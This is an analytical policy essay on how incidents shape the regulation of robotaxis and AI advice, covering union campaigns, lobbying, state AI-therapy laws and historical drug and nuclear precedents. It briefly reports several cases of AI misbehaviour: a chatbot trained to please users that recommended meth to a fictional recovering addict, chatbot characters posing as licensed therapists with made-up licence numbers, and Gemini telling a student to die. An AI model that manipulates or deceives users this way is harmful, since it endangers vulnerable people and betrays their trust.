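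The bill partly passes the counterfactual test. An attentive person at the wheel would probably have stopped for a school bus or kept out of a construction site. But Uber's test car had a person at the wheel when it killed Elaine Herzberg, and people watch the road badly when a machine does nearly all the driving. The bill would require a human in every vehicle, which would cost taxi and delivery companies nothing, because they already employ drivers, but would remove most of the savings from a robotaxi. Looking only for formal exemptions would miss this advantage, because the same requirement applies to every vehicle.

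### Why opponents needed no incident

Massachusetts and New York are part of a wider pattern. By May 2026, bills to broaden the use of driverless cars had stalled that year in at least eight states, including Virginia, Oregon and Maryland. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) attributes this to labour groups, which raised concerns about job losses, road safety and local control.

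The drivers could win without an incident because existing law already favoured them. New York requires a person ready to take control of a test vehicle, and Massachusetts had not legalised driverless ride services. Waymo needed politicians to change the law, and its opponents only had to prevent that. In California, robotaxis already had permits, so opponents needed a change in the law, and union officials there joined the rally after KitKat's death. If this explanation is right, incidents matter most to incumbents where the product is already allowed, and elsewhere they are a useful extra argument.

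Years of news about crashes and stalled cars may still account for much of the hostility in the Massachusetts poll, and without that hostility the unions might have found fewer allies. A poll that asked people why they objected and which incidents they had heard of would help to separate the effect of this news from worry about jobs.

### Washington, DC

Washington's city council has been working on a compromise. Charles Allen, who chairs its transport committee, introduced a bill in May 2026 and published a revised version in November, after a ten-hour hearing with more than 80 witnesses. The revision would allow robotaxis and give rideshare drivers the right to organise and bargain collectively, which independent contractors generally lack under federal law. No other city has tried this combination, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026).

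Each company could run at most 200 robotaxis, and the whole city could have at most 800. The first version let the transport department raise the cap by regulation, but under the revision, raising it would require a new law. This matters as much as the number, because anyone who wants to keep the cap would only have to block a bill, as the unions did in Massachusetts. Companies would pay 7.5 cents a mile, and for the first three years a quarter of the money left after running costs would go to retraining displaced drivers.

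Rogers's account does not trace any of the changes to an incident. Some of them would deal with incidents directly. The transport department could order a company to stop at once if it posed an imminent threat to public safety, and companies would have to report serious crashes within 12 hours. The fleet cap would reduce the number of crashes by reducing the number of cars, but it would not make a car stop for a school bus. Bargaining rights have no bearing on crashes, and a supporter would not claim that they do. A measure that openly offers drivers something is easier to judge than one that presents the same benefit as a safety rule.

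Even if the council passes the bill in 2026, Rogers expects no paid service before 2028.

### The unions' own case

The unions first point to the scale of the possible losses. Darlene Lombos, who leads the Greater Boston Labor Council, said that driverless vehicles would displace about 70,000 app-based drivers and tens of thousands of Teamsters in Massachusetts, according to The Boston Globe's *Driverless car policy facing union, industry traffic jam* (2025). That figure would be right only if nearly every driver lost the work, which would take many years of expansion, if it happened at all. Even a much smaller loss would be severe for the people affected, many of whom bought a car to do the job. Bhairavi Desai of the New York Taxi Workers Alliance told Nessen that Uber had threatened drivers' working conditions, whereas robotaxis threaten "the idea of this job at all".

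They also argue that the companies escape accountability. Desai told THE CITY that if companies start operating before there are rules, those companies will shape the rules. Waymo declined to share the findings of its New York tests, which gives her some support. Its crash data are public, but a city might reasonably also want to know how often a specialist had to take over on its streets.

The argument about local consent is harder to assess. The Teamsters told Bloomberg Government they would oppose any dangerous bill that lacked a human operator requirement and a right for communities to make their own rules (*Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026)). In Massachusetts, unions rallied against a bill that would have stopped towns from banning driverless cars, according to the Worcester Business Journal's *Union pushes back against bill blocking municipalities from banning autonomous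 cars*. Yet unions also opposed Hochul's plan, which would have admitted robotaxis only where a municipality opted in. They seem to value local consent mainly as a right to refuse, since a union that put local choice first would have to accept that Buffalo might opt in.

None of this makes the unions' case dishonest. Voters may decide that keeping people in work is worth paying more for rides, as they do with many other trades. But they can weigh the cost properly only if supporters describe the rules as a jobs policy.

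### Money on the other side

The figures for lobbying in New York are easy to misread, because Uber's largest campaign had nothing to do with robotaxis. Jefferson (2026), in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*, reports these totals for the first half of 2026:

| Organisation | Reported spending | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens for Affordable Rates, which Uber backs | $12.7 million | Changes to car insurance |
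| Uber | $10.3 million | $9.1 million of it went to the group above |
| Waymo | $1.1 million | Robotaxis |

Adding the first two lines would count $9.1 million twice. Apart from that sum, Uber reported about $1.2 million for all its other business with the state, roughly the same as Waymo, and Jefferson does not connect any of it to robotaxis. The insurance group's political committee spent almost $12 million more supporting Hochul's re-election campaign. Uber got most of the insurance changes it wanted, while Waymo's proposal failed within weeks.

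The unions that beat Waymo were strong in an election year because their members vote and campaign, which lobbying records do not measure. Jefferson gives no spending total for the unions, so the figures do not show that Waymo lost because it spent less. Waymo had been spending for years. THE CITY puts its lobbying of city and state leaders at more than $3 million, and SiliconANGLE (2026) gives about $1.8 million since 2019 for the state alone.

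In September 2026 Waymo tried another approach, funding a new group called A Better Road Forward. The group presents itself as a coalition of New Yorkers, and its advisory board includes a former state DMV commissioner and a former council speaker. In *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026), a Waymo spokesperson says that people who are excited about robotaxis lack a platform. Olson would have agreed that passengers rarely organise themselves. But a group that Waymo pays for will speak for passengers only where their interests match the company's, so it is unlikely to campaign for lower fares.

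Yandle's account also applies to opponents of regulation, who can have their own "Baptists", or moral advocates. Jefferson quotes Rodney Stanford of the American Council of the Blind of New York, who says some rideshare drivers refuse blind passengers who have service dogs. His argument is sincere and important, and it also helps a company that wants to sell rides.

### Do safety duties favour the largest AI companies?

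People often claim that large AI developers welcome costly safety duties because small competitors cannot afford them. This reasoning assumes that the costs are fixed, meaning they are the same however much business a company does.

The first version of Washington's bill would have charged $1 million to apply and $5 million for a permit. That works out to $30,000 per car for a company with 200 robotaxis and $600,000 per car for one with ten. The revised version charges $15,000 to apply and $750 per vehicle, or $825 per car for the large fleet and $2,250 for the small one. The new fees still favour large fleets, but not enough to keep a small company out. The bill retains another fixed cost by requiring every applicant to complete 75,000 miles of driverless testing in the city.

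Some of the best evidence from outside AI concerns the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which took effect in 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). In the week after enforcement began, the websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to keep big suppliers such as Google, and the market became 17 per cent more concentrated. The overall change had disappeared by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising. A costly rule can therefore favour large companies, but the effect may be temporary and may come as much from caution among the suppliers' customers as from the cost of compliance.

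The behaviour of AI companies only partly supports the claim that established companies gain from new rules. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate in 2023 that an agency should license the most capable models. Critics saw this as an attempt to shut out competitors, though he also said that the rules should not burden smaller companies. A year later OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. Governor Newsom vetoed it. The companies may not have expected the bill to protect them, or they may have feared the liability more than they valued the protection.

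Legislators can also limit the effect by setting a size threshold. The strictest duties in California's 2025 law on advanced models apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anyone who can afford to train such a model can probably afford the paperwork, since training costs far more. However, a small developer with a dangerous model would escape the strictest duties.

The claim is more plausible for companion chatbots. A few people can build one on another company's model, and California's SB 243 has no exemption for small operators, so a start-up needs a crisis protocol just as OpenAI does. A basic protocol need not cost much, but reliable age checks, independent audits and defending lawsuits could cost far more, and a large company can spread those costs over hundreds of millions of users. No one yet knows whether the law has discouraged new companion apps. A study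 would have to compare how many appeared before and after January 2026, and allow for the lawsuits and bad publicity that might have deterred founders anyway.

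## Licensed professions and the rules against AI advice

Therapists, doctors and lawyers have better legal protection than most drivers, because the law already bars unlicensed people from doing their work. To keep chatbots out, they only need a legislature to extend that rule to software. Since 2025 several states have done this for therapy, after reports that chatbots gave dangerous advice or pretended to be clinicians.

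### Why states license some trades

*The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) traces when 48 states first regulated each of more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020. It finds that concern for the public and practitioners' interests both helped bring in the laws.

To measure the public's stake in regulation, the researchers used descriptions of each job's tasks to score its potential for harm from mistakes, its complexity and how closely it involved other people. States were about 7 percentage points more likely to regulate an occupation in 2020 if it scored one standard deviation higher for potential harm, roughly the gap between an average occupation and one in the top sixth. The increase was also 7 points for complexity, and 9 for contact with people. Therapy probably scores well above average on all three.

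Before 1940, states were also more likely to regulate an occupation that faced more competition from immigrants. Immigrants might have avoided trades that a state was about to license, so the researchers predicted arrivals from where earlier migrants from each country had settled and what jobs those migrants did in other states. One extra predicted immigrant for every native-born worker over five years raised the chance of regulation by about 11 percentage points. Few trades can have faced an inflow that large, so the usual effect was probably much smaller.

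The researchers also collected the founding dates of state associations in nine professions, including medicine, law, nursing and accountancy. Within five years of an association's founding, the state was about 20 percentage points more likely to regulate the profession than a state without one. The probability had not been rising beforehand, which suggests that the associations caused the increase. Still, practitioners may have founded some of them because they already thought they could win a law. Civil engineers were an exception, as their national society at first opposed licensing and new engineering associations had no effect on regulation.

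An association's support for a law does not show that the law is bad for customers. In the economic model that Carollo and colleagues use, practitioners gain when a law keeps out competitors or makes customers trust the service more, so they have reason to back useful rules as well as harmful ones. The model also predicts that the rules will usually be stricter than the public needs, because established practitioners can meet new requirements more cheaply than newcomers can. Such rules tend to last. States permanently repealed less than 5 per cent of all the policies in the data, and later replaced more than half of the milder schemes, such as registration, with full licensing.

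Studies have found that licensing improves some services but not others. Anderson and colleagues reported in 2020 that early laws requiring midwives to have a licence reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7 per cent. Kleiner and Kudrle found in 2000 that stricter licensing of dentists raised prices without improving the teeth of the Air Force recruits they studied. In 2016, Kleiner and colleagues found that a child's check-up cost 3 to 16 per cent less where nurse practitioners could work more independently of doctors, with no detectable change in infant mortality. Licensing seems to have helped most where untrained people were doing dangerous work, while extra restrictions on trained people seem mostly to have raised prices. None of these studies compared professionals with software that costs almost nothing to use.

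### The Illinois therapy law

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act on 1 August 2025, and it took effect immediately. Its main provisions, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, are:

- Nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapy means services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health.
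- A licensed therapist may not let AI make therapeutic decisions independently, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it.
- Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing, keeping notes and analysing anonymised data, as long as they take full responsibility for it. If they record or transcribe a session and use AI to support that work, the client must first agree in writing.
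- The state's licensing department can impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing.
- The law does not apply to religious counselling, peer support, or public self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy.

The law's exemptions for religious counselling and peer support are narrower than they may appear. A software researcher who blogs as levon003 suggests in *An Illinois AI therapy ban* that chatbots for spiritual support remain legal. But the law defines religious counselling as counselling by clergy and other religious leaders, and peer support as support from people with "lived experience" of mental illness or addiction. A pastor could probably use a chatbot while counselling a parishioner, but a company that sold a chatbot as a substitute for the pastor would be taking a legal risk, at least if it promised to improve the user's mental health.

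The definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so the limits on therapists' use of AI apparently do not apply to psychiatrists. Read literally, the definition would also stop psychiatrists from offering therapy at all, which legislators can hardly have intended.

It is also unclear how far the law applies to general-purpose chatbots. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers tells its members that the state can now act against chatbots that offer diagnosis, advice or emotional support in a therapeutic manner. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, says that people can still turn to ChatGPT for conversations that resemble therapy (IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke*). Both may be right, since a company that never offers therapy could fall outside the law even if some users treat its chatbot as a therapist.

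### Who wrote it, and what they cited

The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW-IL) called the bill its own "initiative" in *IL State Rep. Bob Morgan’s Ban on AI Therapists Secures Bipartisan Support*. Many of the chapter's members hold licences that let them provide therapy. The state's licensing department, IDFPR, said the law came out of its collaboration with legislators and the chapter. Officials seldom say openly that such a law is meant to protect jobs, but IDFPR wrote in *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) that the law would protect patients while "also protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers".

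NASW Illinois asked social workers to write to their legislators, warning in *Protect the Future of Mental Health* that without the bill "the integrity of our profession will be at risk". But support extended beyond the profession. When it announced the signing, NASW-IL (2025) thanked the state medical society and the Illinois branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, which has no stake in protecting therapists' jobs. Both chambers of the legislature passed the bill unanimously.

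The supporters cited three main examples of dangerous chatbots, and the law fits some of them better than others.

The first was the death of Sewell Setzer. The law would let Illinois act against a company whose chatbot claimed to be a psychotherapist, as Setzer's mother says the one he used did. It does not stop a company from offering a teenager a romantic companion.

NASW-IL also told members that Google's Gemini had instructed a user to "please die". Gemini gave this alarming reply in November 2024 to a student in Michigan who had asked for help with coursework, a use that a law about therapy does not regulate.

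The department's example was a therapy chatbot that recommended "a small hit of meth to get through this week" to a recovering addict. Researchers had trained the chatbot to win its users' approval, to see whether it would learn to manipulate them, and then tested it on fictional users, including the addict. By Wei and Heim's definition this was an issue, not an incident, though it revealed a danger in training chatbots to please. The news report that the department linked to appeared on 31 May 2025. The bill had passed both chambers by 30 May, so the report cannot have persuaded anyone to vote for it, though it could help explain the law to the public. In NASW-IL's version of the story, the chatbot had told a journalist that it was acceptable to take methamphetamine before driving a cab.

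The law also restricts unlicensed human therapists, although none of the three examples involved one. NASW-IL said the law closed a loophole that had let unlicensed people, including clinicians who had lost their licences, keep offering therapy. According to Illinois House Democrats (2025), Representative Barbara Hernandez promoted the bill partly as a measure against carers who pretend to have medical training. This part of the law may well protect patients, because a therapist who loses a licence for abusing clients could otherwise carry on under another title. It also removes human competitors of licensed therapists, and stories about chatbots are not evidence for this restriction.

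The Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025) was introduced on 28 January 2025, about three months after the Setzer lawsuit, and already included the restriction on unlicensed people. A 2024 hearing on AI in health care had also covered the danger of treating AI as a cheap alternative to expert care. The lawsuit may have made the bill easier to pass, but the chapter had professional reasons to want it anyway.

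### False claims and forbidden advice

Some rules on AI advice in licensed professions forbid operators from presenting a chatbot as a licensed human, while others forbid the advice itself, even if the chatbot is open about being software.

| Measure | What it restricts | May an openly artificial chatbot still give advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, 2025 | Concealing that a mental health chatbot is AI | Yes |
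| California AB 489, 2025 | Implying that an AI has a health care licence | Yes |
| Tennessee, 2026 | Presenting an AI as a qualified mental health professional | Yes |
| Idaho, 2026 | Deliberately having a chatbot claim to provide professional mental health care | Yes |
| Nevada, 2025 | Such claims, and professional care itself | Only if it falls short of professional care |
| Illinois, 2025 | Therapy that no licensed human conducts | Only if it falls short of therapy |
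| New York S7263, not enacted | Advice that an unlicensed person could not lawfully give | Not in the professions covered |

There is good evidence that impersonation happens. In the summer of 2025, a coalition of consumer, labour, disability and digital rights groups asked the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general and licensing boards of every state to investigate Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. Consumer Federation of America's *Illinois Passes Commonsense Controls on Use of AI in Mental Health Care* (2025) describes the complaint. The groups had documented characters that posed as licensed therapists, gave made-up licence numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. A fake licence number can mislead even a user cautious enough to ask for one, and a false promise of confidentiality may lead people to disclose things they would otherwise keep private.

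A rule against false claims passes the counterfactual test for these cases, because an operator that obeyed it would have to stop the characters from making such claims. The rule also gives incumbents little protection, since a company whose chatbot makes no false claims can still compete with them.

Tennessee's law is of this kind. It is less than a page long, applies from July 2026 and allows penalties of up to $5,000 per violation and private lawsuits, according to LexBlog (2026). One senator worried that the wording might apply to developers and stifle innovation. The sponsor, Page Walley, replied that professionals could still use AI. Walley told a committee that concerns from an association of mental health organisations had prompted the bill, according to an automated summary of the hearing, Citizen Portal's *Senate committee advances bill banning AI from advertising as a human therapist*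 (2026). If the summary is accurate, established providers asked for a law in Tennessee as they did in Illinois, but Tennessee's excludes far less competition, so knowing who asked for a law is a poor guide to how much it protects them.

Idaho's rule is weaker still. An operator breaks it only by "knowingly and intentionally" having the chatbot state explicitly that it is designed to provide professional care (Idaho Legislature, 2026). A company whose users create therapist characters could say that it did not intend the characters to make that claim. The rule takes effect in July 2027, along with duties to disclose that a chatbot is AI and to refer suicidal users to crisis services.

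Since January 2026, California's AB 489 has forbidden companies to use terms or design features that imply an AI has a health care licence, or that a licensed person is providing the care. The law covers all the health professions, and the board that licenses each one can enforce it. Its sponsors were the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, and SEIU California, a union with many health workers. Both represent people already working in health care, but the law they backed lets an AI give health advice as long as nobody is misled about its source.

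Utah has the most permissive of the laws specific to mental health chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI, and the law limits advertising and the sale of users' health data. A company gets some legal protection if it writes a safety policy, files it with the state and follows it. Nevada's stricter law, AB 406, forbids companies from programming an AI to provide care that would count as professional practice if a person provided it, with fines of up to $15,000. It also limits therapists to using AI for administrative tasks.

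Lists of state bans often mix the two kinds of rule. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) counts five new state laws that year, most of which rely on the states' power to license therapists. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) includes Tennessee, although Tennessee's law bans only the claim. *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) counts six states with laws aimed at such chatbots, including Utah, which allows them.

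California has so far declined to regulate more than false claims. State senator Steve Padilla's SB 903 would have barred AI from practising psychotherapy but let it support clinicians, as Ibarra (2026) reported in *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026).

### New York's bill on professional advice

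State senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the broadest of these measures, S7263, in April 2025. It would make the operator of a chatbot liable for any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime or break the rules on practising law if an unlicensed person gave it. The Senate's technology committee approved a version of the bill in February 2026. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that under this version a user could sue for actual losses, and could also recover legal fees if the violation was wilful, but that a company that only licensed its model to the operator would not be liable.

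Under S7263, operators could not escape liability by telling users that the chatbot was not human. A disclaimer is a defence against a charge of deception, but the bill forbids the advice itself, just as performing surgery without a licence is a crime even if the patient knows.

Advice is much harder to define than surgery. In the 1960s, lawyers in New York tried to stop Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, from selling his popular book of instructions and forms for avoiding probate. The state's highest court ruled for Dacey in 1967, reasoning that a book addressed to the general public did not advise any particular person. A chatbot falls between a book and a lawyer. If a tenant asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit, the chatbot can recite the statute as a book would, but it can also read the lease and draft a letter. The bill's word "information" could cover even reciting the statute,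 though courts might read it more narrowly.

The bill covers far more professions than those involved in the incidents its sponsors cited. AGG's *Nationwide Wave Ahead* lists medicine, law, dentistry, psychology and social work among them. The amended version of May 2026, *Senate Bill S7263A* (New York State Senate, 2025), defines the covered professions by the articles of state law that govern them, including those on engineering and architecture. According to Perkins Coie, the sponsors' memo quotes a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots posing as therapists. That warning is a good reason to regulate therapist chatbots, but it is not evidence that people come to harm by asking a chatbot about a load-bearing wall, and supporters would need separate evidence for each profession.

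The bill did not become law in the 2026 session. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that it went to the Senate's rules committee on 5 June without a floor vote. Unless the legislature returns to it before the two-year session closes at the end of December, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

A milder bill got further. Gonzalez and Assemblymember Clyde Vanel proposed requiring AI companies to warn users that answers might be inaccurate, after Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several state legislators, including the two of them. The legislature passed the bill almost unanimously, but Governor Hochul vetoed it on 20 November 2026 because it would also have covered artistic and expressive content and might have violated free-speech protections (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Trade groups whose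 members include OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it. A ban on AI advice would probably raise larger free-speech problems than a required warning.

No licensed profession stood to gain from the accuracy warning in Gonzalez's second bill, so her interest in chatbot errors extended beyond measures that help incumbents. She defended the wider package of bills by saying that "people deserve real care from real people", according to StateScoop's *New York considers bill that would ban chatbots*. As an argument for S7263, this assumes that people who lose the chatbot will get care from a person instead.

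### Protection, concern or both

Critics call the bans on advice protectionist, and in Illinois the social workers' campaign and the state's remark about jobs give them good material.

However, the law also restricts the incumbents. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects in *Mental Health Professionals Should Oversee AI, Not Face Sanctions for Doing So* that the law keeps therapists away from tools they could make safer. It says a therapist could not set a client a supervised exercise with a chatbot, such as practising a difficult conversation, while an unlicensed life coach could guide the same client through a chatbot session. The claim about life coaches goes too far, because the law does not exempt them and forbids them to offer therapy under any title. The comparison works better with a peer supporter or a pastor.

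These limits may protect therapists as a group, even though a profession that wanted only to monopolise the new technology would hardly forbid its own members to use it. Without the limits, a clinic could employ one psychologist to supervise a chatbot that talked to hundreds of clients, and dismiss the rest of its staff. The Teamsters' proposal for a human operator in every vehicle would protect drivers in much the same way. A clinician who cared only about patients might also support the limits, so one cannot tell from them which motive mattered more.

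Gerke defends the law on grounds of safety rather than therapists' interests. She points out that nobody checks a therapy chatbot's training or safety the way states check a therapist's, and that federal regulators do not review products sold as "wellness" tools. Chatbots also tend to mirror their users to keep the conversation going, which can reinforce harmful thinking. She doubts that a $10,000 fine will deter large companies. Her safety concerns are good reasons for oversight, but they equally support testing and approving chatbots, which would let the safe ones stay on the market.

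Carollo and colleagues repeat a possibly apocryphal story about a governor who asked the representatives of a trade whether they wanted a licensing law to protect the public or to eliminate competition. Their spokesman replied that they wanted "a little of each". The Illinois record fits this answer. Consumer groups and civil libertarians shared the social workers' concern about false therapists, and the social workers were open about their professional interest. Calling their campaign exploitation would require evidence that the chapter knew its examples did not support the law, and none has emerged. There is a stronger case that the law protects incumbents in effect, because it removes competitors whether or not they deceive anyone.

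Tennessee and California adopted rules that professionals wanted, but those rules do little to keep honest competitors out. S7263 would protect many professions, though the public record does not show that any of them wrote it.

### People with no professional to turn to

For some users, the alternative to a chatbot is no help. More than 120 million Americans live in areas that the federal government classes as short of mental health professionals. In a 2023 federal survey, about 46 per cent of adults with a mental illness had received no treatment in the past year, though not all of them will have wanted it. Legal help is even scarcer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that Americans on low incomes got no help, or not enough, with 92 per cent of their substantial civil legal problems.

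Kyle Hillman of the National Association of Social Workers' Illinois chapter called it "a dangerous myth" that AI can fill the shortage of therapists. He may be right that chatbots cannot do a therapist's job. But a ban doesn't add therapists, and its effect on patients depends on where they go for help instead.

Whether a ban on chatbot therapy helps people overall depends on how well the chatbots work and how many users switch to a therapist. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a therapist improves a person's well-being by 5 points, a chatbot by 2 and no help by 0. After a ban, people who switch to a therapist gain 3 points and people who go without help lose 2, so the ban helps on balance only if more than 40 per cent switch. If the chatbot instead makes people worse by 1 point, the ban helps even if nobody switches. The trials described earlier suggest that some chatbots help adults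 under supervision, but they give no figure for the unsupervised apps that most people use. There is also no good evidence on how many people switch.

Gerke says that some therapy apps appear to have left Illinois already. The state's law could therefore move users from products designed for therapy to general assistants that were not, without making it easier for them to see a therapist. It might also slow research into which is safer, because it has no research exemption. R Street argues that a licensed professional could not lawfully supervise a study in which people with mental health needs had therapeutic conversations with an AI. Colorado's bill made an exception for research and training, according to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26 1195* (2026).

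New York has already had a similar dispute over human advisers. The non-profit Upsolve wanted to train volunteers who were not lawyers to give free advice to people sued over debts, mostly on how to fill in the state's one-page form for answering the lawsuit. Many such defendants never answer and lose automatically. A federal judge let the programme go ahead in 2022, but an appeals court set that decision aside in 2025 and sent the case back under a standard more favourable to the state. S7263 would base chatbot operators' liability on the same restrictions on unlicensed advice. If a volunteer may not lawfully tell someone how to fill in the form, the operator of a chatbot that did so could also be sued, even if the advice was free and correct. The user would have to show a loss to recover damages.

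## When incidents misdirect regulation and when they improve it

A ban on chatbot advice does harm if the people who lose the chatbot get no other help. Most rules that follow an incident have some cost of this kind, and a simple formula sets it against what the rule achieves:

net benefit = harm prevented − compliance cost − benefits lost through delay or exclusion

All the terms need a common unit, such as money or serious injuries, and people can disagree about the conversion. The wages a protective rule protects for drivers do not count as a separate benefit here, because they come mostly from passengers paying higher fares.

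Distortion is a mismatch between the effort regulators put into preventing a harm and how much of that harm they could prevent. If an agency could prevent more injuries by moving an inspector from robotaxis to truck brakes, its effort is distorted. A harm can get too little attention as well as too much. Even a very large harm deserves few inspectors if they can't do anything about it.

### What a year's delay costs

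Waymo's published figures imply that its cars have about 0.20 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles than human drivers would have had. Its fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, or 208 million a year. Keeping the fleet off the road for a year would mean about 42 more such crashes if people drove all those miles themselves.

They probably wouldn't, because some passengers would take a train or stay at home, and robotaxis also drive empty between trips. The benchmark is Waymo's own, and Teoh and colleagues' benchmark for San Francisco is much lower. The table shows the result under less favourable assumptions.

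| Assumption | Extra serious crashes from a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Waymo's benchmark, and every mile replaces human driving | 42 |
| Human drivers crash half as often as the benchmark | 20 |
| Only half the miles replace human driving | 20 |
| Both of the less favourable assumptions | 9 |

With Waymo's benchmark, the fleet reduces serious crashes if more than about 5 per cent of its miles replace human driving. These totals are for the whole fleet, though. A state that keeps out a service that drives 200,000 miles a week would have about two more serious crashes a year, too few for anyone to notice in its statistics.

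A pause can still prevent more serious crashes than it causes. On the most favourable assumption, stopping the fleet for four weeks would lead to about three more serious crashes. If regulators see a 12 per cent chance of a dangerous defect, the pause is justified provided that finding and fixing the defect would prevent at least 27 serious crashes. A narrower restriction, such as the freeway ban, can be justified by a smaller expected benefit because the rest of the service continues.

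Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research institute, studied a much longer wait in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. They ran the comparison under hundreds of combinations of assumptions about how fast the cars would improve and spread. Over the long run, the early start saved more lives in every combination, and in many of them it saved more than half a million additional American lives.

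The early start saves more lives largely because a new kind of car takes decades to replace the old ones. But this result holds only if the public tolerates crashes that a stricter policy would have avoided. A disaster in the first years could set the technology back further than a delay would have. The result is also less relevant to Waymo than it first appears, since the company's reported 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would already pass the 75 per cent standard. However, RAND's model counts deaths, and Waymo's record is still too short to show whether it would meet the standard on that measure.

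### Two American drug laws

In the autumn of 1937 more than 100 Americans, many of them children, died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide. Sulfanilamide was a useful early treatment for infections, but the S. E. Massengill Company had dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and had checked only the product's flavour before selling it. No law required safety tests, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that they contained alcohol.

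A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In 1938 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to show the FDA that a drug was safe before selling it. This requirement easily passes the counterfactual test, since a few animal tests would have revealed the poison. Such tests are also well worth their cost, given the deaths they could prevent.

Congress strengthened the 1938 drug law in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The existing law had worked well in this case, since Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety. The main new requirement was proof that a drug is effective. That requirement fails the counterfactual test, because thalidomide was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry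 since 1959, chiefly over its prices, and the scandal revived a struggling bill. But the 1962 amendments also tightened the rules on drug trials, which did fit the case. The manufacturer had given thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors as an experimental drug, and some American babies were harmed.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the cost of the amendments. Companies introduced roughly 40 new drugs a year before 1962 and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman predicted from the size of the market that the number would have stayed near 40 without the amendments, so he attributed the whole decline to them. He found little sign that new drugs had become more effective on average, and concluded that patients were worse off by the equivalent of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their medicines.

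Critics objected that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness in the 1960s. During that decade, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. By this comparison, the amendments roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, and something else explains the rest of the decline.

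Peltzman may also have underestimated the benefits. Under the amendments, the FDA reviewed some 3,400 drugs already on the market and found about 1,000 of them ineffective. Patients had been paying for those drugs, and some had presumably gone without a better one. The amendments therefore look less harmful than Peltzman thought, but his basic point about delay still holds. Officials who approve a dangerous drug can expect hearings and photographs of victims, while those who delay a good one get few complaints, because few of the patients who die waiting for it know it exists.

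### After Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to some useful reforms. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, describes how a presidential commission prompted federal regulators to improve operator training and emergency planning. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose staff inspected plants and compared their performance.

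These reforms were well suited to the causes of the accident. A valve had stuck open and operators had misread what was happening. Much the same had happened in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island. An institute that circulated such lessons might have prevented the accident. American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their potential output in 1980 and nearly 90 per cent in 2000, partly because of better training.

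Tougher inspections also did harm that nobody saw at the time. The economist Edson Severnini studied the shutdown of two large nuclear plants in the Tennessee Valley in 1985, after regulators had become stricter. Coal plants replaced almost all the lost electricity. Particle pollution rose near those coal plants, and babies born in the most affected places weighed less. The nuclear plants had real safety problems, so the shutdown may also have prevented harm, but a regulator who looked only at nuclear accidents would have missed the lower birth weights.

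The accident's harm to the industry as a whole is harder to estimate. Utilities cancelled many planned reactors between 1980 and 1984, and The Option Space notes that regulators approved no new ones until 2012. But the accident can explain only part of this decline, because orders had collapsed years earlier.

### Harms without a memorable case

Some harms get too little attention because no single case stands out. Suppose mistaken reassurance from a chatbot leads one user in 100,000 to see a doctor too late. Among 800 million users, that would be 8,000 people. Each case would look like ordinary bad luck, and few families would think to complain about the chatbot.

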